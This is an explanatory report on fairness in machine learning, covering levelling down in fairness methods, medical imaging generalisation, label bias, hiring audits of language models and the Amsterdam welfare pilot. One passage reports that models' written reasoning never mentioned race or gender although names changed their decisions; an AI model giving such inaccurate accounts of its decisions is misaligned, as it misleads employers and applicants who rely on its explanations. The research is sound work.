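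Software that maximizes accuracy under a parity constraint tends to change decisions in both groups, because changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy least, and each group has some. If the groups' true positive rates are 60 and 80 percent, moving both to about 70 percent usually reduces accuracy less than raising the lower rate to 80, which would require changing predictions that are more certain.

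Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on income and credit data. The toolkits achieved parity by raising the worse-off group's rate and lowering the better-off group's. The paper calls this levelling down, but it is closer to a transfer, since one group gained. These runs alone do not show whether the better-off group's loss was necessary. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose instead requiring a minimum acceptable rate for every group, and report that this can help worse-off groups without harming the others. They also say that the usual reports do not show how common levelling down is, because they give only the gap between groups and not each group's rate.

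#### Losses for everyone in image recognition

The clearest evidence of levelling down comes from face photographs. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, trained models to recognize attributes such as eyeglasses and compared accuracy between people labelled male in the dataset and everyone else. Averaged over 13 attributes, every existing fairness method they tested made the model less accurate for both groups. Most narrowed the gap because the group with higher accuracy lost more.

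A fairness constraint on training errors may do little for a large image model, because the model can fit its training photographs almost perfectly. Its training error is then near zero in both groups, which leaves the constraint nothing to correct. The gap in error rates between the groups appears only on new photographs. A method can still narrow that gap by making the model less accurate overall, since a model that guesses at random has equal error rates in both groups.

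Zietlow and colleagues got better results by generating synthetic photographs. With 10,000 real training images, the method raised accuracy for the worse-off group from 85.7 to 85.9 percent and raised overall accuracy slightly. But the gap in true positive rates grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so a buyer who compared only the gaps would have chosen the less accurate model.

They then split people into four groups, by sex and by whether the person had the attribute, and generated extra images for whichever group was doing worst. The table shows averages over 32 attributes, with about 160,000 real training images.

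| | Ordinary training | With targeted synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for the worst-off group | 61.7% | 68.1% |
| Overall accuracy | 87.4% | 85.8% |
| Gap in true positive rates between the sexes | 22.0 points | 12.3 points |

There was a trade-off here, but it benefited the worst-off group. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging models by this group's error rate and collecting more data from it.

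#### Transfers between groups in tables

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same effect in tabular data. It applied eight methods to 32 tasks and ran each of the 256 combinations 20 times. The better-off group's selection rate fell in 52 percent of cases, while the worse-off group's rose in 64 percent and fell in 3 percent. With reweighting, for example, the better-off group's average selection rate fell from 48.9 to 44.6 percent, and the worse-off group's rose from 34.8 to 38.5 percent.

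The published counts do not show which changes happened together, so they give only a range for how often levelling down occurred. The better-off group's selection rate fell without a detectable rise in the worse-off group's rate in at least one and at most 84 of the 256 cases, or up to about a third.

Some of the datasets are weak. Cruz and Hardt avoided two of the five that Chen and colleagues used, the COMPAS data because of its errors and a German credit dataset because it has only 1,000 records from the 1970s. A higher selection rate also does not always help people, since some may receive loans they cannot repay.

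Chen and colleagues also applied the best recent method to the worse-off group alone. That group still gained, the other group lost nothing, and accuracy was similar to when the method was applied to everyone. The overall selection rate was only about one percentage point higher on average. A lender with money for more loans could do this, but Johnson County could not, because adding one person to its list of 500 means leaving someone else off.

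*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares bias mitigation methods by whether they achieve fairness without harm, both in image models and in models that handle images and text.

### Taking a fair model to another hospital

All these experiments tested models on data from the same source as the training data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, also tested models on data from other sources. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or the absence of disease. They compared patients by age, race, sex, and race and sex together.

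Ordinary models missed disease much more often in some groups than in others, by up to 30 percentage points between age groups. For enlarged hearts, the gap in false negative rates between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 was 20 points. Several fairness methods closed this gap and left the models about as good at ranking sick patients above healthy ones. But among models that looked for X-rays with no disease, those with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration, which is the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues proved.

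Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere too, but fairness did not carry over as reliably. In five of 16 combinations of condition and patient attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In another three, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. In the remaining eight, it was a reasonably good guide to fairness elsewhere.

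One model trained at Stanford, for example, misclassified sick men and sick women there as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, that error rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women, which produced a gap of 3.2 points.

Across 42 tests at new sites, models whose internal features revealed the least about patients' age, race or sex did better on average than models chosen for having the smallest fairness gap at the original site. A developer can measure this without data from the new hospital, but choosing a model this way only makes fairness there more likely. There is less evidence on race, because Stanford's was the only outside dataset that recorded it. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, concludes that a model's fairness in testing does not guarantee its fairness in a new setting.

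### When the test labels carry the same bias

A hospital can discover that a model fails on its own patients by testing it on them, but it is much harder to discover that the test labels are wrong. The employer in the earlier example had 1,000 applicants in each group. Its reviewers judged everyone in group A correctly but wrongly rejected 100 of the 500 qualified applicants in group B.

| | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true qualifications |
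|---|---|---|
| Model that copies the reviewers | 100% | 95% |
| Model that selects exactly the qualified people | 95% | 100% |

The second model equalizes selection rates and gains five points of accuracy, but an experiment that used the reviewers' labels would show a five-point loss.

*ABCFair* (2024) found this reversal in real data. It used a dataset on school performance that has both a biased and an unbiased label for each record, and trained models on the biased labels. Fairer models were less accurate when tested against the biased labels but more accurate when tested against the unbiased ones. The methods that had looked best on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. This result comes from one dataset, and few others have both kinds of label.

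*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) deliberately added varying amounts of label errors and, separately, reduced the disadvantaged group's share of the training data. Label errors reduced fairness much more than underrepresentation did, mainly by lowering the disadvantaged group's true positive rate. Even a low rate of label errors could have a sizable effect. A developer who responds to a fairness gap by collecting more records from a small group may therefore leave the larger problem, label errors, uncorrected.

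How much this weakens the other experiments depends on their labels. El Salvador's education ministry can count who came back to school, so the label for dropping out is probably close to the truth. Johnson County's label was a new jail booking, which depends partly on whom the police arrest. If they arrest Black residents more readily than white residents who behave the same way, a list with equal true positive rates, which reaches the same share of Black and white residents who would be booked, may still reach different shares of those who need mental health care, and no test on booking records would show this.

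## Arguments and experiments on language models

Each model in those experiments did one job, such as ranking people by their risk of returning to jail, but a large language model can do many. Its developer trains it to predict the text in an enormous collection of writing, then trains it further to follow instructions. An employer can write a paragraph of instructions (a prompt), paste in a CV, and have the model judge the application, without needing records of past hires. However, the developer tested the model without knowing that this employer would use it for hiring, or what the prompt would be.

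### The argument that no general model can be fair

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that certain fairness criteria conflict with each other. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, make a stronger claim, that a general-purpose language model cannot satisfy even one nontrivial criterion across all its uses. The core of their argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can hide protected attributes from a model that learns from free text.
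2. A general model serves too many uses and populations for one standard of fairness.
3. Products combine several models, and fair parts can make an unfair whole.

The premise about hiding attributes bears on a common defense against charges of bias, which is that the decision did not use the attribute in question. When couples noticed that the Apple Card gave wives much lower credit limits than their husbands, Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, replied that it did not base decisions on gender. A lender can delete the column for sex from a table of applicants, but free text has no such column. Deleting attributes from text can also remove information that readers need. In an example from Anthis and colleagues, Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Without the mention of Portugal, readers can't work out that she probably went to Brazil. Other signals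 are harder to find. Spanish and German mark gender in their nouns, and people of lower status tend to use "I" more. Language models can guess the age, location and sex of Reddit users from their posts.

Group fairness criteria compare rates between groups within a population, but the text used to train a language model is not a list of people and does not supply that population. Different tasks also require opposite treatment of the same attribute. A lender should ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need to know a patient's sex, and a model may need to use information about sex to help someone write an email about how men and women behave at their office. A developer who removed every attribute that is sensitive in some context would leave the model with little useful information. The number of tests also grows quickly. Testing 10 protected attributes across 20 uses and 50 countries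 requires 10,000 comparisons, and if each attribute has just two values, their combinations define 1,024 subgroups.

Anthis and colleagues support the premise about combined models with Dwork and Ilvento's proof that a system built from fair components is not necessarily fair. They also cite Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 generated pictures of racially diverse people in historical settings where almost everyone had been a man of European descent. Outsiders had trouble working out how the system's text input had led to those pictures.

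Another argument is that the usual criterion for fairness to producers, comparable exposure, is useless when a language model learns from people's writing but sends no one to their websites. A search engine can treat coffee shops fairly by giving them comparable exposure. If a language model explains how to roast coffee using information from websites it never sends anyone to, those websites all get equal exposure because they get none.

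### Whether the argument covers a single use

Suppose an employer in Ohio uses one version of a language model, with one fixed prompt, to decide whom to interview for warehouse jobs. The model reads each CV and answers yes or no. The employer knows the task, the applicants and the legally protected attributes, so it can sample applicants and compare selection rates across groups, as it would for any other model.

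Anthis and colleagues object that even in a narrow use like this, the model's training text has no identifiable target population. That is a reason to expect gaps in selection rates, but the employer can still measure those gaps with a sample of the people the model evaluates, regardless of what text it was trained on.

The other premises also become much weaker. The model can probably infer an applicant's sex from the CV, but so can an ordinary model with access to proxies. This rules out a promise that the model has no information about anyone's sex, but not a promise about how many women it selects. If a recruiter makes the final choice after reading the model's answer, the employer can measure who gets an interview instead of testing each stage separately.

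The argument therefore implies that a developer cannot promise that a general model will be fair wherever customers use it. A promise about one fixed use faces only the difficulties described in earlier sections. Anthis and colleagues recommend testing models in specific contexts. They acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically or measure how far a model can partly satisfy the criteria.

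"Impossible" is also a little too strong for the general case. They cite a theorem that no nontrivial model can perform fairly on all data distributions, but a real model is used on only some of them, and a developer could train it to refuse certain tasks, such as ranking job applicants. They also use "intractable", which is closer to what they show.

But the use has to stay fixed. An employer that rewrites its prompt has a new system to test, and experiments on hiring suggest that adding a few sentences can create a gap.

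### Telling the model to be fair

Most of these experiments copy a method from economics. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers identical CVs under different names. The CVs with white-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks than those with African American names. Since only the names differed, they must have caused the difference in callbacks.

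Earlier studies applied this method to language models and found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed most of the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such an instruction still worked when the prompt looked more like a real employer's. They used 111 real CVs from information technology, having excluded nine very long ones. They gave each CV names that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and asked the model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

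The main tests used three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open ones (Gemma-2 27B, two sizes of Gemma-3, and Mistral Small 24B). Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the figures describe the technology as it was in 2025.

The anti-bias instructions worked with a bare prompt. Karvonen and Marks then kept the same instructions but added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page.

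| Prompt | Gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates |
|---|---|
| Bare prompt, open models | Less than 2 points |
| Details about Meta added, Mistral Small | 11 points |
| Details about Meta added, commercial models answering yes or no | 6 to 9 points |
| The same, but the models write out their reasoning first | None measurable |
| The same, plus an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent | The gap returns |

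The last row uses the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly every candidate. The largest gap was 12 percentage points averaged over the four anti-bias instructions, and 15 points for a single instruction. Every gap favored Black candidates over white candidates and women over men. The gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial gaps.

Karvonen and Marks did not find out why the instructions stopped working. They suspected that phrases praising diversity on Meta's page might combine with the anti-bias instruction to favor Black candidates and women, but deleting all of those phrases left the gaps about the same size. They also suggest that fairness in simple tests may not generalize to different situations, even for race and gender, which developers have prioritized. That is plausible, but it does not explain why company details would favor one group over another.

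An employer could not have caught the problem by reading the models' explanations. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for keywords, had GPT-4o review them, and found none that mentioned race or gender. They also looked closely at 63 CVs for which changing the name had changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. The model's written reasoning never mentioned the candidate's race or gender.

An instruction can also widen a gap. Although published in April 2026, *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models from 2023 and early 2024, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers used 120 CVs from 24 fields, with either male and female names or gender-neutral names followed by pronouns. They asked in separate queries how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them, making roughly 180,000 queries in total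 for most models.

Across all models, women were 14.5 percent more likely to be hired than men with the same CV, and the models generally rated them as more qualified. But five of the seven models offered women less pay on average. The largest pay gap was in consulting, where one model, Mistral, offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Across all fields together, the gap was less than three cents.

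Gerszberg and colleagues then tried two changes to the prompt. One asked for a reason with each answer, and the other told the model to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly. Neither consistently reduced the bias. With one of the modified prompts, a version of Llama 2 was up to three times as likely to hire women as men. When the names came with pronouns, GPT-3.5 showed no statistically detectable difference in hiring with the original prompt, but a very clear one with the diversity sentence added. Asking for reasons also made the models 15 to 40 percent less likely to hire candidates overall.

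Gerszberg and colleagues measure bias as one minus the p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the measured one if there were no real difference. This measure is weak. A p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap, so a tiny gap can count as extreme bias if there are enough queries. They also expect an unbiased model to have a p-value near 1, but when there is no real difference, p-values usually fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Their counts of how often a prompt "succeeded" are therefore less informative than the hiring rates and pay offers.

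### Editing the model instead

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing what happens inside the model. As a language model reads, each of its layers represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. These lists are points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and researchers have found that a concept often corresponds to a direction in that space. The method finds the directions for race and gender and removes the differences along them:

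1. Give the model short artificial texts about people from two groups, such as Black and white candidates, and average its activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
3. Calculate b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. While the model is judging CVs, move every activation v to that midpoint:

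v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. If one group's average position is 3 and the other's is −1, then the midpoint b is 1. An activation at position 4 moves to position 1 and does not change in any direction perpendicular to u. The method does this at every layer and for every piece of text, for both race and gender. A simpler version, which moved activations to zero instead of the midpoint, damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could no longer give valid answers.

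After the edit, the remaining gaps were typically below one percentage point and always below 2.5, both for the details about Meta and for a highly selective job at General Motors. The loss of general ability varied by model. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Mistral Small lost 0.1 points and Gemma-2 lost 0.5, while the two Gemma-3 models lost 1.1 and 3.7. In settings that had no bias before the edit, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 percentage points.

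The edit also worked when the CV had no name. Karvonen and Marks added a line that placed the candidate in an alumni network at either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favored candidates from Howard and Morehouse, and the edit removed most of the gap. A college also signals prestige and location, so race may not explain the whole gap. But the race direction came from separate texts that signaled race in other ways, so the edit's success suggests that race explains a large part of the gap.

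This partly addresses an objection from Anthis and colleagues, who wrote that a developer would have to alter a model with "surgical precision" for one task at a time, and that current methods could not do this. An employer can turn the edit on for screening CVs and off for drafting emails. However, Karvonen and Marks tested only two attributes with two values each, and left out the detailed job descriptions that real screening would include. The method does not guarantee a small gap on untested prompts. It also requires access to the model's internals, and Karvonen and Marks applied it only to open models.

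Equal treatment of identical CVs does not lead to equal selection rates, because real applicants' CVs differ. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), who work for a company that sells a competing product, tested nine language models on about 10,000 real applications with personal details masked. For the best of these models, the lowest impact ratio across racial groups was 0.81. An edit that made the models ignore race completely might leave such a gap in place if the gap reflects differences in experience or education.

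### Clues that remain in anonymous CVs

Employers often remove candidates' names before screening. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether candidates' languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies can still reveal their group. The study used 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are newer than those in the other hiring experiments but older than the leading models of late 2026.

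In a study set in Singapore, Tan and colleagues collected 100 job descriptions and generated one CV for each. They made 40 versions of every CV by adding a section that suggested the applicant was a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman, with five versions for each of the eight groups. For example, one version for a Chinese man lists Mandarin, a robotics club and building computers. Including the originals, this made 4,100 CVs.

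The models identified the groups almost perfectly. They inferred ethnicity mainly from the languages listed on the CVs. When Tan and colleagues removed the languages, Gemini 3 Flash's score for guessing ethnicity fell from 0.97 to 0.13, where 1 is perfect. The models inferred gender from the activities, volunteering and hobbies. When shown the full CVs, 32 human volunteers did about as well as the models.

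In one test, each model compared a CV with the extra section to the same CV without it. The table shows how often the version with the extra section won, counting a tie as half a win and averaging over all 18 models.

| Type of job | Chinese | Caucasian | Malay | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male | 59.2% | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| Mostly female | 63.8% | 61.2% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Balanced | 64.8% | 60.8% | 59.3% | 58.0% |

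Tan and colleagues treat any departure from 50 percent as a failure, because the added details are irrelevant to the job. But every group is above 50 percent, which suggests that the models simply favor CVs with more information. The differences within each row, which range from 3.5 to 6.9 percentage points, matter more for fairness between groups.

In the other test, each model scored every CV from 1 to 100, and Tan and colleagues counted how often each group's CVs received the top score for the job. If the added details made no difference, all 41 versions would tie every time. On average, the groups reached the top score only about 30 percent of the time, and the best and worst groups were 6.3 percentage points apart. A gap of about that size, such as 33 versus 27 percent, would give an impact ratio of 0.82, just above the 80 percent threshold.

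Chinese men ranked first on average in both tests. Indian candidates ranked lowest in the direct comparisons, and Malay women in the scoring. The models agreed on the order much more than chance would explain. When Tan and colleagues asked for a short explanation with each answer, the average gap rose slightly in both tests, but roughly as many models improved as got worse. In a follow-up, they told four smaller models to give identical candidates identical scores, and the average gap fell only from 6.7 to 6.1 points.

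Some of the added details may be relevant to the job, since a robotics club could suggest technical skill. Tan and colleagues therefore repeated the direct comparison for 98 of the jobs with only the languages added. In all four models they tested, the version with Mandarin won most often. The gap between the best and worst language group ranged from 0.8 points for Mistral Small to 13.3 points for GPT-5 mini. None of the job descriptions required a particular language, but about three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so an employer might still have reason to value Mandarin.

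Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical details, and they warn that their figures do not estimate how much discrimination real applicants face. An employer could remove the clues in this experiment by deleting these sections along with the names. But as with other proxies, deletion can also discard useful information, such as the languages an applicant speaks, which can matter a great deal for some jobs.

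### Overt and covert bias

Karvonen and Marks found that models favored Black candidates and women, whereas Tan and colleagues found that models tended to favor Chinese and Caucasian men. The studies differ in country, groups and models, so the contrast may have more than one cause. One possible cause is the difference between overt bias, which appears when a prompt openly asks about a group, and covert bias, which appears only when the group is implicit.

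The best-known evidence for covert bias concerns dialect. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and in Standard American English without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, although their answers to direct questions about Black people were much more positive. The newest model tested was GPT-4. Tan and colleagues cite a similar result by Bai and colleagues, who found that models that pass explicit fairness tests still make biased word associations. They also cite Li and colleagues, who studied decisions by language model agents and found that more advanced models sometimes had less explicit bias but more implicit bias.

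Models trained mainly on examples that name a group may learn to be careful only when they recognize such an example. The hiring experiments only partly fit this explanation. In the college test, the models favored candidates from historically Black institutions even though race was implicit, so indirect clues do not always reverse the direction of the bias. Tan and colleagues did not repeat the tests of dialect or word association, but their results show that newer models can still respond to group membership that a CV never states.

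An employer should therefore test its system on the clues that its applicants' CVs contain. Even changing the dialect of a text may be too simple a test. Anthis and colleagues point out that someone from another group would realistically differ in more than writing style, such as in schools, jobs and interests, and nobody knows exactly which of those differences a test should include.

### What developers report

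Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists three tests under "bias and integrity": political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. The benchmark asks questions about people in short scenarios and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes, especially when the text does not contain the answer. Anthis and colleagues consider such benchmarks informative, but argue that a good score does not make a model fair. None of the three tests measures how often the model would recommend men and women for an interview.

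According to the card's summary, the models "perform similarly to our previous models" on prompts about bias and integrity, among other topics. A reader therefore needs the earlier models' results to know how much bias remains.

Political even-handedness concerns fairness between viewpoints rather than between groups of people. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes Anthropic's goal of training Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth and quality, and reports an automated test of six models. It does not claim that Anthropic has eliminated political bias, and it sets no limit on how much a model may have.

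An employer cannot use these results to predict the gap in its own hiring, because even tests designed for hiring did not predict what happened when Karvonen and Marks added a company description. Anthis and colleagues ask developers to share information about how people use their models and how the models respond to real prompts, so that outsiders can design tests that resemble those uses.

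## What happened in three deployed systems

Tests before release miss much of what happens once an organization uses a system on real people. Researchers, journalists and a court have documented three deployed systems in detail: a score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, a model that Amsterdam tried out on welfare applications, and a system that Meta built to settle a lawsuit over housing ads.

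One case is enough to refute a general claim, such as that a model which passes a careful fairness test will stay fair in use. A case with good records can also show where the trouble started. But three cases can't show how often deployed systems treat groups unfairly, and these three are unusual because outsiders obtained figures that most organizations keep private or never calculate. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports' account of its own audit, Rotterdam never ran code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency never audited its model for bias.

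### A health score that predicted cost

Many US health systems offer extra care to patients with complex needs and use a risk score to decide who gets it. Obermeyer and colleagues (*Science*, 2019) obtained the scores that one commercial algorithm gave to patients at a large hospital, along with those patients' medical records.

The algorithm's label was the patient's future medical spending. The scores were well calibrated for that label, because Black and white patients with the same score later cost about the same. But health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, as Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) explain in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*. At the score that automatically put patients forward for the program, Black patients averaged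 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

Suppose two patients have the same three illnesses, but one sees a doctor less often and costs $6,000 a year instead of $8,000. If the program admits everyone with a predicted cost above $7,000, the lower-cost patient has to become sicker to get in.

To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing relatively healthy white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

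A health system could not adopt that selection, because the simulation used illnesses that a model has to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore trained new models on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the label was cost, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

The developer repeated the analysis on its own data, which covered about 3.7 million insured patients, and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then kept the features and the training method but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

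About a sixth of the measured gap remained, and the true remainder may have been larger because the count depends on recorded diagnoses, and people who see doctors less often have fewer of their illnesses recorded. The figures also come from a test on existing data, so they don't show how many more Black patients received extra care afterwards.

Ragnedda and Ruiu conclude that the original model was "competently predicting the wrong thing", and warn that an audit that starts after an institution has chosen its objective may certify an unequal policy. The warning holds for an audit that uses only the model's own label. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault through an ordinary statistical comparison of the model's scores with illness, an outcome the developer had not trained the model to predict.

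### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare check

Amsterdam chose its target more carefully and knew from the start that fairness would be an issue. In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

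When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to an investigator. The investigator may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. The city finds nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a system that was meant to take over the caseworker's first check. The city wanted it to flag fewer people, find more applications with errors, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

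The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. They also chose a type of model whose calculations people can follow. The model scored each application and flagged those above 0.56.

#### The labels and the metric

The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, each labeled by whether the application had been worth investigating. City officials admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect one group, the model could learn the same bias. The records were also unrepresentative, because more than half were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the people they dealt with.

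The city chose to measure fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that needless investigations do harm and that each group should bear an equal part of that burden. Lighthouse Reports calculated this metric and three others for the original model.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of the whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, of the whole group (the city's metric) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
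| Wrongly flagged, of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those flagged (1 − precision) | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

The base rates can also be calculated from the table. Dividing the city's metric by the false positive rate gives the share of each group who needed no investigation, which was 53.0 percent of Dutch and 40.3 percent of non-Dutch applicants. The base rates, or the shares who did need investigation, were therefore 47.0 and 59.7 percent. Both are so far above 7 percent that the test data, like the training data, must have contained a much higher share of suspicious applications than caseworkers normally see.

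The difference in base rates makes the city's metric more lenient than it looks. The metric equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group who need no investigation, so a group with a high recorded base rate can have a high false positive rate and still pass. If the city had cut the non-Dutch figure to 13.70 percent, the same as for Dutch applicants, the non-Dutch false positive rate would have been 34.0 percent (13.70 divided by 0.403). A non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would still have been about 31 percent more likely to be flagged than a Dutch applicant who needed none.

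#### The first test and the reweighting

The city tried the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators checked those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's metric, the model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

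The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which the Pulitzer Center says organizations rarely do before deploying such a system. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labeled worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labeled that way. The city could count each of the 40 as 1.25 people and each of the other 60 Western applicants as 0.83. It would reverse the weights for the non-Western applicants, counting each of the 60 as 0.83 and each of the other 40 as 1.25. In the weighted data, half of each group is labeled worth investigating, and the model no longer gains accuracy by treating signs of a non-Western background as suspicious.

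The method worked on the data the city had, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrong flags. But the city had not tried to correct other gaps, and the gap between men and women remained. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, as did the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong.

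Amsterdam was encouraged, and its entry in the public register of algorithms, *Researchworthiness*, states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and assesses applications better than a staff member. Deloitte, a consulting firm, and the city's data protection officer had approved the project, but in March 2022 a council of welfare recipients and their advocates asked the city to stop, arguing that the experiment was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that a model reweighted by nationality could still discriminate against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

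#### The pilot

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through Smart Check, this time with real consequences. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

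In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that the pilot was over. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The register now lists Smart Check as "out of use" but still includes the claims of equal treatment that the city made before the pilot.

### Why the bias may have reversed

Chance is one possible explanation. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women, the gap would be 2.2 percentage points with a margin of error of about 3.1 points, so it could easily be due to chance. If the rates were 20 and 24.4 percent, the gap would be 4.4 points with a margin of about 4.1, and chance would be a less convincing explanation.

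The cutoff was probably too low. Lighthouse Reports points out that the model learned from data in which most applications were suspicious, so its scores ran too high for ordinary applicants. This explains why the model flagged so many people, but not which groups it wrongly flagged. The city could have fixed the excessive flagging by raising the cutoff.

A fall in base rates should have led to more wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants, but the pilot found more among the Dutch. In the earlier example, where the city's metric was 13.70 percent for both groups, the false positive rates were 25.9 percent for Dutch and 34.0 percent for non-Dutch applicants. If those rates stayed the same but only 7 percent of each group needed investigating, the model would wrongly flag about 24 percent of Dutch and 32 percent of non-Dutch applicants.

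Reweighting may have overcorrected. It treats the two groups as if their base rates were equal. If non-Western applicants did make more errors in their applications, reweighting would lead the model to underestimate their risk and overestimate that of Western applicants, which fits the pilot's results by nationality. But the tests after reweighting had shown no overcorrection, and the gap between men and women also reversed, although the city had not reweighted by sex.

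The investigators who judged the flags may also have affected the result. A flag counted as wrong when an investigator decided that the application was in order. If investigators cleared women and Dutch nationals more readily than other people, the model would appear to flag those groups wrongly more often, however well it worked. The caseworkers' own wrong flags followed the same pattern, as we would expect if this explanation were right. However, investigators also judged the flags in the first test, where the pattern was different, so the explanation holds only if they judged differently once their decisions had consequences.

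Lighthouse Reports says the decline in performance is hard to attribute, and the published evidence doesn't settle the cause. European data protection law kept the newsroom from seeing individual records, so it sent its tests to the city, which ran them and returned totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. A second team of investigators could have tested the last explanation by rechecking a random sample without knowing who had been flagged. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, but the city council was unlikely to agree.

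Smart Check is also difficult to compare with the caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced their first check during the pilot, which left nothing to compare it with, but the Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each application alongside it. After the pilot, the city went back to the caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. The pilot was good evidence that Smart Check was not ready, but nobody showed that the people it harmed would have fared better without it.

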